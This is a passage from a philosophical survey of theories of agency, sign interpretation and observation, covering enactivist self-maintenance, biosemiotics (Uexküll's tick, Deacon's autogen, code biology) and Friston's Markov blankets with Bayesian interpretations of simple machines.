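4. The system modulates its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. Inside it are three kinds of molecule, A, B and C. It takes in food F, gives off waste W and makes membrane molecules M:

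A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Adding the reactions and cancelling B and C gives A + F → 2A + W + M. Each round turns one A into two, so the cycle can continue, and also produces material for the membrane. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle running but slowly enough to avoid bursting. These limits give the protocell its norms, and on this account it becomes an agent when it controls the flow across its membrane or swims towards food.

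A tornado also helps to maintain itself, as does the pattern of rolling currents that forms in a layer of liquid heated from below. Barandiaran calls these self-organising systems but not agents. When the weather changes, a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going. It also lacks specialised parts that contribute in different ways, as the food cycle and the membrane do in the protocell. The same is true of the candle flame. These differences explain why we speak of a cell's needs more readily than a flame's. They also give "succeeding" and "failing" a definite meaning for the cell, though they don't prove that a need creates an "ought".

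Barandiaran and colleagues say that under this definition life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. A machine could also qualify if it had the right organisation. Ordinary machines do not, because their parts don't depend on one another to keep existing. A robot can stay intact while switched off for a year. Even if it recharges its own battery, people built it and replace its worn parts.

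Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the results of an agent's behaviour must affect whether it can continue, so a system that only optimises a function chosen by somebody else is not a model of agency. This counts against calling a thermostat an agent and raises a difficulty for a language-model agent, whose weights do not depend on its success at a task.

### Work, constraints and current functions

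Other versions of the idea start from energy. In 2000 the biologist Stuart Kauffman defined an agent as a system that "can act on its own behalf in an ...". He was interested in how such a system gets work done. Fuel burning in the open air releases its energy in all directions, but an engine's cylinder constrains the energy so that it pushes a piston. Unlike an engine, which doesn't build its own cylinder, a cell uses some of the work it does to build the membranes and enzymes that channel its energy, and these make further work possible.

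Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed this into what they call closure of constraints. A constraint directs a process without being used up by it, as blood vessels direct the flow of blood. The flow carries materials that help to repair the heart, and the heart keeps blood moving to the tissues that maintain the vessels. A system has closure when its constraints maintain one another like this, although it still needs food and energy from outside. Moreno and Mossio attribute agency to the constraints that govern the system's interactions with its environment, such as the flagellum that propels a bacterium. The goal of this agency is to maintain the system's whole organisation.

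Moreno's earlier work with Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo tied autonomy to metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that restriction, and because of the gliding bird they would also object to defining action by energy alone. But Kauffman's cycle explains how an organism can be a source of activity without breaking any physical law.

These accounts avoid the main oddity of theories based on history, which is their treatment of Swampman, Davidson's accidental duplicate. Swampman's heart pumps blood through a body that keeps the heart alive, so the heart has a function from its first beat, and Swampman can act.

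Malfunction is harder to explain without appealing to history. If a heart's function depends on what it contributes now, a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function, and so cannot malfunction. Barandiaran answers that the other parts of a system depend on each part making the right contribution. When someone's kidneys fail, the rest of the body still needs clean blood. A historical account still handles dialysis patients better, because a machine now meets that need, so the need can't show that their kidneys are failing.

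### Does self-maintenance explain goals?

A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn whichever way the gazelle turned. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that such facts about what the cheetah would do are what make the chase goal-directed, and that self-maintenance accounts don't capture them. These accounts describe a circle of causes in which a movement helps keep the animal alive and being alive allows it to move. But we can't tell from this circle how the animal would have moved in different circumstances.

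Fulda contrasts these accounts with Denis Walsh's ecological account of agency, which links the concepts of goal, repertoire and affordance. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep, despite disturbances, by adjusting what it does. The system's repertoire is the range of things it can do. An affordance is anything in its situation that helps or hinders it in reaching the goal. A bacterium swims towards glucose because glucose is an affordance for nourishment, and if the glucose were elsewhere or the usual route failed, the bacterium would use another part of its repertoire. The goal explains the movement because the movement is the appropriate way to reach it in the circumstances.

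Barandiaran accepts Walsh's point that, in a goal-directed system, the means depend on the goal. He replies that the system's metabolic organisation maintains this dependence by producing and selecting the different means. He can therefore explain why the bacterium would have done something else, if he describes its capacity to regulate itself as well as the benefit it gets. Di Paolo's adaptivity already requires such a capacity. Fulda's criticism is justified against any account that mentions only the benefit.

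The ecological account has the opposite weakness. It deliberately leaves out what a system consists of, so it can't distinguish a cheetah from a guided missile without a further criterion. The missile also turns when its target turns, and can reach it by many routes. Fulda agrees that the missile's goal comes from its designers while the cheetah's is its own, but this difference isn't visible in the pattern of pursuit.

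Fulda proposes to combine the two accounts. Biologists would define agency by the ecological pattern and use the self-maintenance account to explain how organisms produce that pattern. Physicists can treat viscosity in the same way. They can define it by how a fluid resists flowing, whether the fluid is honey, water or milk, and then investigate separately how the different molecules in each fluid produce it.

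This division of labour is sensible for explaining behaviour, but it gives up the idea Barandiaran and colleagues most wanted to keep, that self-maintenance is part of what makes something an agent. Without that idea, it would be unclear why the missile's goal belongs to its makers. It would be better to use the ecological pattern to show that there is a goal and self-maintenance to help show whose goal it is.

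### Actions that do not serve survival

Fulda argues that the self-maintenance account has the wrong norms because it seems to distinguish only survival from death, whereas an animal that snaps at an insect and misses has failed but will probably live. The objection doesn't work against Barandiaran and colleagues, who allow success and failure to come in degrees. They require only that an agent's modulation should help to maintain some of its processes, and they count a tension or imbalance as a threat even when it isn't immediately dangerous. A missed meal can therefore count as a failure, since it leaves the animal hungrier and with less in reserve.

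Other actions are harder to connect with survival. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) mentions writing a book, watching a film and voting in an election. A hunger striker even acts against survival. Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that people maintain more than their bodies. Suppose someone runs every morning. Running builds the fitness and routine that make the next run easier, and the habit fades if the runner stops. The habit therefore has its own conditions for continuing, and missing a run can be a failure even if it doesn't harm the body. Similarly, the hunger striker may be maintaining a political identity while harming the body.

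This makes the account much more plausible for human beings, but also less strict. Almost any repeated behaviour can be described as maintaining the habit of behaving that way, just as a lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is. To avoid this, enactivists have to identify the processes that make up a habit and show that each would weaken without the others. They also have to say who acts when norms conflict. A smoker's habit sustains itself while damaging the body it needs, and the definition doesn't settle whether the smoker who lights up is one agent or two self-maintaining systems in conflict.

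Reflexes raise the reverse difficulty, because they serve survival but may not involve the whole organism. A blink protects the eye, but a fairly separate mechanism produces it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that an agent must act as a whole and not under the control of one part, but they leave open whether reflexes are actions.

### Kittens, telephones and companies

In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Cummins (2014) argues that whether an observer attributes agency to something depends on how the observer frames the situation. If we treat the mother and kitten from the earlier example as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside that system, and the pair seems to meet all three conditions.

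Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, as worded, does not clearly exclude the pair of mother cat and kitten. Every process in the two cats depends on some other process in the pair and supports another. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that outside processes don't belong to a system if they don't depend on it in return. The kitten would die without its mother, but she could live without it. If everything in the network must depend on everything else, at least indirectly, the mother is part of the kitten's environment. The definition needs this stricter reading, since otherwise an observer could combine organisms at will and the regress would return.

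Tomczyk uses Cummins's point about framing to argue that a person and a smartphone can form a single agent when each continually affects the other, but concedes that the person supplies the intention and the self-organisation. The stricter reading also counts against treating this pair as one agent, because the phone would still exist if nobody used it. It is more natural to say the person acts by using the phone. But the same reasoning excludes a pacemaker from the person whose heartbeat depends on it, which is harder to accept. Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of tools among their open questions.

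Groups make a stronger case for agency without a living body. Tomczyk thinks some qualify, although their living members make this possible. John Mingers objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave whenever they like or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the components of a social system. One communication leads to another, as an order leads to an invoice and an invoice to a payment. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people who make them.

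A company fits the definition better if we take its components to be jobs and routines. The sales staff bring in money that pays the accountants, the accountants keep the company solvent enough to employ sales staff, and each job would lapse without the others. When income falls, the company may cut its prices, which changes its dealings with customers and helps keep the jobs going. If it goes bankrupt, it has failed by a standard that comes from its own organisation. But its owners may close it even when it is profitable, because they want their money for something else. Insofar as they can, the company's survival is a means to their goals. The company has a goal of its own only to the extent that its routines work to keep it going whatever the owners want.

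## Interpreting signs as the mark of life

Enactivists say that sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to keep itself going. Biosemioticians add that an organism also has to find what it needs, usually by relying on something else that indicates it, such as a smell. They regard this as interpreting a sign. Many of them hold that all living things interpret signs and that nothing lifeless does, which would put the semiotic threshold at the beginning of life, long before brains evolved.

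### The tick and its world

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the classic example in the 1930s. A mated female tick climbs a bush and hangs from a twig. She has no eyes, but she lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off. If she lands on an animal, contact with its hairs sets her crawling. When she reaches a warm, bare patch, she bores into the skin and drinks.

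Uexküll described each of these steps as a functional cycle. The organism senses a feature of something (a perception sign) and acts on that thing (an action sign). The action changes the situation so that the first feature no longer matters. Once the tick is among the hairs, she responds to contact instead of the smell. The features an organism can sense and act on make up its *umwelt*, the world as it matters to that organism. The tick's umwelt does not include the mammal's colour or the difference between a deer and a dog.

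The tick survives without being able to recognise a whole mammal. *Theses on Biosemiotics* (Kull, Deacon and colleagues, 2009) says that signs are economical in this way, because an organism needs only one aspect of a thing to act on it. Relying on one aspect also means that the organism can go wrong. Uexküll reported that a tick will bore through an artificial membrane and drink any liquid behind it that is warm enough. Kull and colleagues also compare the functional cycle to a fallible inference, with the perception sign as the premise and the action as the conclusion. They are wary of the word "inference", though, because defining signs by it might be circular.

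### Signs wherever there is life

The American linguist Thomas Sebeok suggested in 1968 that a full understanding of semiosis might turn out to be "no less than the definition of life" (quoted in Hoffmeyer, 2010, *A Biosemiotic Approach to the Question of Meaning*). He later asserted that semiosis occurs wherever there is life and nowhere else. According to Zhou (2025), in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*, this implies that biologists who leave signs out have missed something essential to living things, and that anyone who finds signs throughout the physical universe has gone too far.

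Hoffmeyer applies Peirce's scheme to animals by treating behaviour as the interpretant, as when an animal takes smoke as a sign of danger and flees. He goes further with birds that pretend to have a broken wing. A fox takes the clumsy movements to mean an easy catch and follows the bird away from its nest. If the trick is pure instinct, Hoffmeyer says, then evolution has made the interpretation by turning many single encounters with predators into a general rule. This stretches the word "interpretation" a good deal, because natural selection, unlike the fox, has nothing to gain from interpreting anything.

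Stjernfelt (2002), in *Tractatus Hoffmeyerensis*, separates signs from consciousness. He thinks that we can infer from a system's behaviour that it uses signs, but that nobody yet has a method for establishing that it is conscious. For him, sugar is a sign to the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He admits that any part of a functional cycle could count as a sign for any other part in a broad sense, so he reserves the word for parts that are small and stable compared with the process they guide. This definition needs more conditions, because an ignition key is also small and stable compared with the running of an engine, and few people would say that the engine interprets the key.

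### Seven conditions

Kull, Deacon, Claus Emmeche, Hoffmeyer and Stjernfelt met on the Estonian coast in August 2008 to work out what biosemioticians agree on. Their theses give seven conditions for semiosis:

1. **Agency:** there is a unified system that can produce behaviour directed at an end.
2. **Normativity:** the sign can misrepresent, and the response to it can either help to preserve the living system or harm it.
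3. **Teleo-functionality:** the interpreting is part of a larger process with an end, and it succeeds or fails by that end.
4. **Form generation:** interpreting a sign produces a new physical structure, which serves as a sign of the earlier one and helps the function to continue.
5. **A separate sign vehicle:** whatever carries the sign is insulated from the processes that it guides and that reproduce it.
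6. **Categorisation:** no two occurrences of a sign are physically identical, so the system treats similar ones as a single type and gets by with a few typical responses.
7. **Inheritance of relations:** the links between signs and what they stand for persist through genes, nervous systems, social learning or some other kind of memory.

A thermostat does quite well on categorisation because it responds the same way to every temperature below its setting. It fails the conditions about purpose because its purpose is its owner's, and it builds nothing that keeps it going.

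Kull and colleagues call the list a rough sketch and admit that they cannot yet describe precisely how an organism interprets. One can assume that there is an interpreter in people and complex animals, but for a cell one has to say which processes do the interpreting, without imagining a tiny reader inside. They expect a "threshold zone" at the origin of life rather than a sharp line. There is no semiosis below the zone, and the properties of living things probably appeared in stages within it. They could not agree on whether function and semiosis always occur together.

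They do take a side on where functions come from. Against theories of selected function, they argue that selection needs something that already maintains and reproduces itself, and that the parts of such a thing have functions before any evolution has taken place. This view is close to that of the enactivists. It also matters for agency, the first condition on the list. If semiosis requires agency, an account of agency has to rest on something other than sign use, such as self-maintenance.

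### Kull's criterion of choice

Kull (2018), in *Choosing and learning*, offers a much shorter test, defining semiosis as choosing between options that are present at the same time. Kull's example is eye movement. At any moment there are many places to look, and our eyes jump to one of them, usually without our intending or noticing it. In Peirce's terms, the sign is ambiguous until the choice is made, and the choice is the interpretant that ties the sign to one object.

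A rule such as "if x, do y, otherwise do z" offers no choice in this sense, because a system can follow it one step at a time. Kull thinks semiosis starts when two or more habits apply at once and conflict, so that the organism does not know what to do. An animal breathes almost automatically, but in bad air it may have to choose between breathing faster and moving away. If a habit becomes completely automatic, it turns into a mechanical code and is no longer semiosis.

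By this criterion, the tick's fall might not involve a sign. If she always drops at the smell, and nothing competes with dropping, she is following a code. Kull believes that Uexküll's functional cycles do include options, but only observation could show that a given animal has them. The criterion therefore makes Sebeok's thesis falsifiable, since biologists might find an organism that only ever follows fixed rules.

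The criterion is hard to apply, however. A programmer can write two conflicting rules and have the program choose between them at random. Kull would probably reply that the program processes its rules one after another, whereas real options exist together within an organism's subjective present. He concludes that choice, semiosis and subjectivity always occur together, and that semiotics is incompatible with physicalism. An observer who sees only behaviour can't tell whether a system has a subjective present, so Kull gives up the advantage that Stjernfelt claimed for signs over consciousness.

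### The autogen

In *Steps to a science of biosemiotics*, Deacon (2015) looks to chemistry to explain what a system must be like for anything to be a sign *for it*. He argues that the system has to benefit from the information, and that to benefit it must be both needy and fragile, tending to fall apart but organised to counter that tendency. Even the simplest cell is too complicated to show how this works, so Deacon devised a simpler system called an autogen, which resembles a virus that can reproduce without a host.

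In the version he published in 2021, two reactions support each other:

A → C + N, with F as the catalyst

D → F + G, with C as the catalyst

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. A and D are raw materials from the surroundings, and N and G are side products. The process then runs as follows:

1. F helps to make C, and C helps to make F, so the numbers of both grow quickly wherever there is enough A and D. This is reciprocal catalysis.
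2. Molecules of G fit together by themselves into a closed shell, as the proteins in the coat of a virus do.
3. G is most plentiful where the reactions run fastest, so shells tend to close around a supply of C and F.
4. The materials inside the shell run out and the reactions stop. The autogen is now inert.
5. If something breaks the shell and there is more A and D nearby, the reactions start again and produce new G, and a shell forms around the catalysts. If the contents have scattered, two shells may form instead of one.

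The autogen's shell keeps its catalysts from drifting apart, and the catalysts produce the material for the shell. After many repairs, none of the original molecules may remain, but the same arrangement continues. Deacon says that the autogen can therefore succeed or fail at something, and that by rebuilding itself it interprets damage as a sign of what is not itself.

He then adds parts to make the interpretation more complex. He holds that nothing is an icon or an index in itself, because that depends on how a system interprets it. For instance, a thermometer is an index of the temperature to someone who reads it, but an icon to someone who is reminded of a drinking straw. Joslyn (2021), in *Semiotic and Physical Requirements on Emergent Autogenic System*, accepts this for symbols but thinks it is less true of icons.

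The simple autogen parallels the icon. Its only response is to rebuild, so it treats every kind of damage alike. For Deacon, iconic interpretation is this failure to distinguish.

**The sensitive autogen** parallels the index. Its shell weakens as more molecules of raw material stick to the outside, so it is most likely to break open where there is plenty of material to rebuild with. Autogens whose shells break too early or too late leave fewer copies, so selection can adjust the breaking point. Deacon takes the weakening to be a sign of how suitable the surroundings are.

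**The autogen with a template** parallels the symbol, or at least the arbitrary link between a symbol and its object. The template reduces wasteful reactions, which become more of a problem as the kinds of molecule increase. Five kinds can meet in 10 pairs, but twenty can meet in 190, and most of the extra reactions would waste material. Deacon supposes that side product N resembles the nucleotides that carry energy in cells. An autogen could store these molecules safely by linking them into a chain, in no particular order. Catalysts would stick to the parts of the chain that fit their shape, and those that ended up close together would react more often. Chains that favoured useful reactions would spread. A chain that began as an energy store would come to record which reactions the autogen needs, as DNA does for a cell. Deacon calls the relation "code-like" but says it falls well short of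 explaining the genetic code.

Nobody has made an autogen. Deacon describes it as a thought experiment that chemists could test, since catalysis and self-assembly are both familiar processes. He thinks it shows that interpretation needs no interpreter inside the system. In his account, the whole cycle of breaking and rebuilding does the interpreting, not any molecule within it, and the autogen also benefits from the interpretation.

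### Copying, switching and interpreting

Joslyn asks whether such systems have ever existed in nature and what would break the shells, a step the whole cycle depends on. His main objection is to the word "reference". He says that in the early autogen "we are still just copying". Interpretation would require the system to take one thing as standing for another through a code, as a cell does when it builds proteins from DNA.

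In *Data and context*, Dickins asks who the sign is produced for. He compares the damage to an input that flips a switch. We can explain what caused the damage and how it affects the rest of the system without referring to a sign. He concludes that Deacon's model "can be expressed semiotically, but it does not have to be".

In his 2023 reply to commentators, Deacon maintained that the autogen shows chemistry can give rise to signs, though he did not claim that this is the only way it could happen. He also stressed the difference between a system that starts and directs the work of interpreting by itself and one that depends on something outside to do so. This partly answers Dickins, because someone installs a switch for a purpose, whereas the autogen's response serves the autogen itself.

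The objections are convincing for the simple autogen but less so for the sensitive one. Damage to the simple autogen is what the autogen repairs, and it does not stand for anything else. The sensitive autogen's shell, by contrast, weakens when a few molecules stick to its surface, but the weakening is useful only if the surroundings hold a supply of raw material, and the shell could weaken without one. If a useless molecule had the same shape as the raw material, it would stick to the shell too, and the autogen would break open where it could not rebuild, which would be the same kind of mistake as the tick's at the membrane.

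In *Discussion of the Conceptual Basis of Biosemiotics* (Robinson, Southgate and Deacon, 2010), Andrew Robinson and Christopher Southgate likewise hold that an autogen (then called an "autocell") interprets only once it can respond to its surroundings, which the simple autogen cannot do. They also notice that when a sensitive autogen responds, it breaks its shell and destroys itself, so its only gain is in the number of new autogens. Deacon answers that the interpreter is the whole lineage, not one collection of molecules. He allows the simple autogen a primitive "ur-semiosis" in which function and sign are not yet distinct. This concedes a lot to Joslyn and Dickins, because if nothing distinguishes the sign from the function, the word "sign" adds nothing to the description.

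### Where signs begin

The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco put the semiotic threshold much higher than any of these authors. In the 1970s he defined a sign as something that can stand for something else by established social convention. Smoke can be a sign of fire for people who have learned to connect the two, but stimuli and the genetic code fall below the threshold. This definition keeps the word "sign" clear and suits the study of culture. However, Zhou objects that confining signs to culture leaves their origin unexplained. It also makes the fox's response to the bird different in kind from a hunter's, even though the bird has fooled both.

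Marcello Barbieri accepts that cells involve meaning but not that they involve interpretation. He was editor-in-chief of the journal *Biosemiotics* until the end of 2012, when he resigned and founded a rival field, code biology, with eleven colleagues. According to Zhou, Barbieri defines a code as a set of rules that connects two independent kinds of thing through adaptors, where the rules could have been different. When a cell builds a protein, the adaptors are small molecules called transfer RNA. Each one binds to a group of three letters in the genetic message at one end and carries a particular amino acid at the other. Chemistry does not determine which letters go with which amino acid, so the connection is a real code. Copying DNA into RNA does not involve a code, because the shapes of the molecules determine the result directly.

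Barbieri defines interpretation as choosing between meanings according to context. In his view, this requires memory and the ability to draw conclusions from limited evidence, and he finds these only in animals with brains. Kull agrees that interpreting means choosing and that following a code is not enough, but they disagree about whether a single cell ever chooses. Barbieri complains that biosemioticians avoid this question by defining "interpretation" to include what cells do.

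Zhou considers the complaint reasonable but finds a gap in Barbieri's own account. Sometimes a transfer RNA carries the wrong amino acid. The laws of chemistry allow this as readily as the usual pairing, so something other than chemistry must make it wrong. Barbieri says that the cell makes the code, but unless the cell has a stake in the outcome, this doesn't explain why one pairing is correct. Zhou proposes that the simple autogen provides such a stake and calls its self-repair "operational interpretation". He expects Barbieri to regard this as one more redefinition, which would be partly justified, since a need can explain why an outcome counts as an error without anything having been interpreted. Deacon objects to code biology for a different reason. He argues that a code only links one set of items to another, and that one could describe the parts of a car engine in the same way, so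 calling something a code does not show that either set means anything.

Others place the threshold lower than Sebeok did. Robinson and Southgate suggest that a single RNA molecule that changes shape in response to its surroundings might interpret them, provided that selection had favoured the response. Peirce sometimes went further. Deacon quotes him as finding thought "in the work of bees, of crystals, and throughout the purely physical world". If Peirce meant this literally, he recognised no threshold. A crystal grows in a regular pattern, but nothing counts as a mistake for it, and it has no needs that a mistake could frustrate. Deacon's shell forms in much the same way as a crystal, and on his account it contributes to interpretation only when coupled to the catalysts it protects.

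Biosemioticians also disagree about what a semiotic agent is, as Morten Tønnessen found when he surveyed them in late 2013 on the terms "agent" and "agency". Most respondents did accept four core attributes: goal-directedness, self-governed activity, the processing of signs and choice of action. Tønnessen adopted these four and applied them to organisms, parts of organisms and systems larger than an organism. But the 2009 theses partly define semiosis by agency, so partly defining an agent by its use of signs is circular, and neither definition helps with a disputed case such as a bacterium. Only the other three attributes can settle such a case, and enactivists and Dennett already offer tests for those.

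### Is "sign" another word for "cause"?

Biologists often write that molecules "signal" to or "recognise" one another, and most regard this as shorthand for chemistry. Deacon concedes that much of biosemiotics only renames processes that molecular biologists already understand, and that in this form it is unlikely to help laboratory research. The word "sign" would be more than a new name only if it described something that an account of causes leaves out.

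Kull and colleagues give the example of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. Nobody could guess this function from the molecule's shape alone. Once we know it, we can expect the part that binds oxygen to stay much the same through evolution, and other forms of the molecule to appear where the need for oxygen differs, as it does before birth. Large animals on another planet would probably need some carrier too, even if its chemistry were different. This is a good argument that biologists need the idea of function, but it does not show that they need the idea of signs, because haemoglobin can carry oxygen without representing it.

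The tick is a better case, because calling butyric acid a sign does add something to calling it a cause. If someone smears the acid on a stone and the tick drops onto it, the acid caused the fall, just as it would have if a deer had been below, and the causal chain is complete. But a list of causes leaves out that this fall was a failure, and that ticks respond to the acid because it usually comes from a mammal. The response concerns an animal that isn't there. Deacon's example of a silent burglar alarm is similar, since the owner learns from the silence that nobody has broken in, although nothing has happened to the alarm.

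Other theories can explain the same responses without calling them interpretation. On Millikan's view, the tick's inner state represents a mammal because dropping helped earlier ticks only when a mammal was below. An evolutionary biologist could likewise use variation and selection alone to predict that sensitive autogens would come to break open at the best moment. Biosemioticians add the claim that all living things, and only living things, respond in this way. It is plausible that all living things do, since every known cell adjusts to its surroundings. The claim that nothing else does is harder to defend, because a smoke alarm also responds to smoke on account of fire and can be wrong. To exclude the alarm, biosemioticians have to argue that a system interprets only if the need behind its response is its own, and for this they rely on the enactivists' account of self-maintenance.

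## What makes a system an observer

A smoke alarm registers smoke, whether or not it interprets the smoke as a sign. Some accounts would call it an observer for that reason alone, while others require an observer to have beliefs, a language or thoughts. The accounts differ partly because researchers developed them to answer different questions. Cyberneticians asked where descriptions come from, neuroscientists asked how a brain could have beliefs about the world, and physicists asked when a measurement has a result.

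### The observer in the description

Cybernetics began as the study of control and feedback in systems such as thermostats. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, called for a "second-order" cybernetics that would also study the people who describe such systems. Someone who says a thermostat has a goal has already decided what belongs to the system and what counts as success. Von Foerster thought a complete description should include the observer who makes these decisions.

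His laboratory published Maturana (1970), *Biology of Cognition*, which contains the best-known statement of the idea: "Anything said is said by an observer." Maturana's observer can deal separately with an organism and its surroundings. For example, when the tick drops onto a stone smeared with butyric acid, we see both the acid and the stone, but the tick deals only with the acid. Maturana defines an organism's niche as everything the organism can interact with, and its environment as what the observer sees around it.

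Maturana does not think that every organism is an observer, although he thinks that every organism has cognition, with or without a nervous system. By cognition he means acting in ways that help to maintain oneself, so a bacterium qualifies. Observing takes several further steps:

1. A nervous system lets an animal respond to relations among the signals from its senses. Light changes the cells in a cat's eye, but what changes the cat's behaviour is the pattern of their activity when a bird is in view.
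2. One animal can direct another towards something, and its behaviour then represents the interaction towards which it directs the other.
3. Some animals can treat these representations as further things to interact with. They can describe their own descriptions, and so become observers.

In a later essay, *Cognition*, Maturana set out to show how living systems "may develop a language and become observers". Language matters because describing a thing means relating it to other things, whereas the tick cannot compare the acid with the stone. To relate things in this way, the describer must be able to treat a thing and its relations as separate topics.

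Even if every description comes from an observer, there may still be a fact about which systems are agents. Every report of a mountain's height comes from somebody who measured or estimated it, but a surveyor's mistake doesn't change the height. Maturana sometimes claims more than that every description comes from an observer. He writes that a system keeps its identity through change only with respect to an observer, and that past and future exist only for observers. *Distinguishing the Observer* interprets him as accepting only realities that observers bring forth by drawing distinctions. On that interpretation, a bacterium could be an agent only relative to the distinctions an observer draws.

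This stronger claim, that living systems exist only through an observer's distinctions, conflicts with Maturana's own explanation of observers as living systems that acquired the ability to describe. If the claim were true, observers would have had nothing to develop from. Maturana also says that an organism's own organisation defines its boundary. Observers choose the distinctions, as with Abel and colleagues' frames, but whether a bacterium meets a given definition of "agent" can still be a matter of fact.

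### Beliefs behind a boundary

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from statistics and doesn't require language. His free-energy principle concerns systems that last by keeping to a limited range of states, as a fish stays in water. Such a system needs a boundary, which Friston describes as a Markov blanket. If η stands for the states outside, μ for the states inside and b for the states of the boundary, *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the condition as

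p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Once we know the state of the boundary between a system and its surroundings, knowing the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. A brain's boundary consists of the sense organs and muscles, and a bacterium's includes the cell membrane.

A thermostat illustrates this. Suppose a room is cold half the time, the sensor is right nine times in ten, and the switch follows the sensor nine times in ten. We ignore the boiler's effect on the room for now. If we know only that the switch is on, the probability that the room is cold is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If we know that the sensor reads "cold", the probability is 0.9, and looking at the switch as well doesn't change it. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between the switch and the room.

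Friston's next step is to read internal states as beliefs. Each state of the boundary goes with a typical internal state and with a probability distribution over external states, so we can pair the two. When the sensor reads "cold", the switch is usually on and the room is cold with probability 0.9. We can therefore read "on" as a 90% belief that the room is cold. *Answering Schrödinger's question* argues that any system of the relevant kind *must* encode such a distribution, because it keeps its "surprise" low. Surprise here is −ln p(s), where s is the state of the senses, so it is high when the senses are in a state that is improbable for that kind of system. Free energy adds a second term:

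F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the encoded distribution differs from the correct one given s, and is never negative. A system can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that its senses return to a more probable state. Someone who feels unexpectedly cold can conclude that the window is open and then close it. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference. In the full heating system, the boiler would also belong to the blanket, because the inside affects the outside through it.

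### Too many blankets, or too few

Blankets are easy to find if we can look for them anywhere. *Answering Schrödinger's question* mentions one made of carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a particular province. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which defends the approach, describes any organism as a near-infinite regress of blankets within blankets and calls their boundaries "essentially relative and variable". If everything with a blanket has beliefs, a person contains an enormous number of believers.

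Yet the strict definition may exclude the organisms it was meant for. Living things constantly exchange energy and matter with their surroundings, and *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two models of such systems. One difficulty is that the inside and the outside can both keep traces of an earlier exchange after the boundary has lost them. For example, sugar inside a bacterium may indicate sugar nearby even if none is touching the membrane now.

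Defenders have responded by relaxing the definition. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows blankets to move and change with the thing they surround, which helps with flames and organisms. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports that essentially all systems have blankets as the number of dimensions grows, if the blankets can be "soft", or slightly leaky. If so, having a soft blanket doesn't distinguish observers from other systems.

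Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) make a more basic objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish two uses of "Markov blanket", named after Friston and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a scientist's statistical model, whereas a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but justify few philosophical conclusions, while Friston blankets could justify more but need strong theoretical assumptions. Dividing a country into regions on a weather map may help with forecasting, but it doesn't show that each region has a point of view.

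Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where it has no neighbours arbitrarily close to it, and among the real numbers, where it has infinitely many. He adds that the free-energy principle is physics rather than metaphysics, and that scientists can treat its models as useful fictions. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but if we only model a system *as if* it had beliefs, the model cannot establish that the beliefs belong to the system.

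A Markov blanket may not be intended as a sufficient condition for being an observer. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2018) hold that every living system has a blanket, but that only systems whose active inference is "adaptive" are autonomous. Their account, like the enactivists', therefore depends on what a system does to keep itself going.

### When a machine's states can count as beliefs

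*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets a clearer condition, requiring the same kind of consistency with Bayes' rule as the formal work on Dennett's stance. It considers a machine that receives inputs and changes state in response. To interpret the machine, one assigns each state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world, which is the machine's supposed belief, and chooses a model of how the world produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes of state match the changes in belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

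One of their examples is a machine that receives a series of heads and tails and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose we interpret it as deciding between a coin that lands heads 2/3 of the time and one that lands heads 1/3 of the time, with no initial preference. Each head doubles the odds of the first coin and each tail halves them, so the odds are always 2^d to 1 and the machine needs to remember only d. At d = 3, it "believes" with probability 8/9 that the coin is the first one.

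The same machine can also be interpreted as deciding whether a coin lands heads 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. The odds are then 3^d to 1, and at d = 3 the probability is 27/28. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that something else might, such as a designer's intention or a history of selection. Appealing to such factors would mean returning to the teleosemantic theories, because the consistency condition constrains how beliefs change but not what they are about.

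Their condition allows for error because it depends only on the machine, not on the world. If heads and tails arrive in strict alternation, the counter still treats them as independent tosses and is consistently wrong. On Friston's account, by contrast, the model comes from the actual statistics of the system and its surroundings.

The condition is too weak to exclude very simple machines and too strict for noisy ones. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, with a model in which there is nothing to learn. A switch that copies the latest sensor reading also has a less trivial one, which treats it as always certain of the temperature because the model assumes that the sensor never errs. But a finite machine can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If noise could push it from any state to any other after any input, the same evidence could lead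 to different beliefs, which Bayes' rule forbids. Real devices and cells are noisy, so a useful test would have to allow approximate reasoning. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning.

### Wigner's friend

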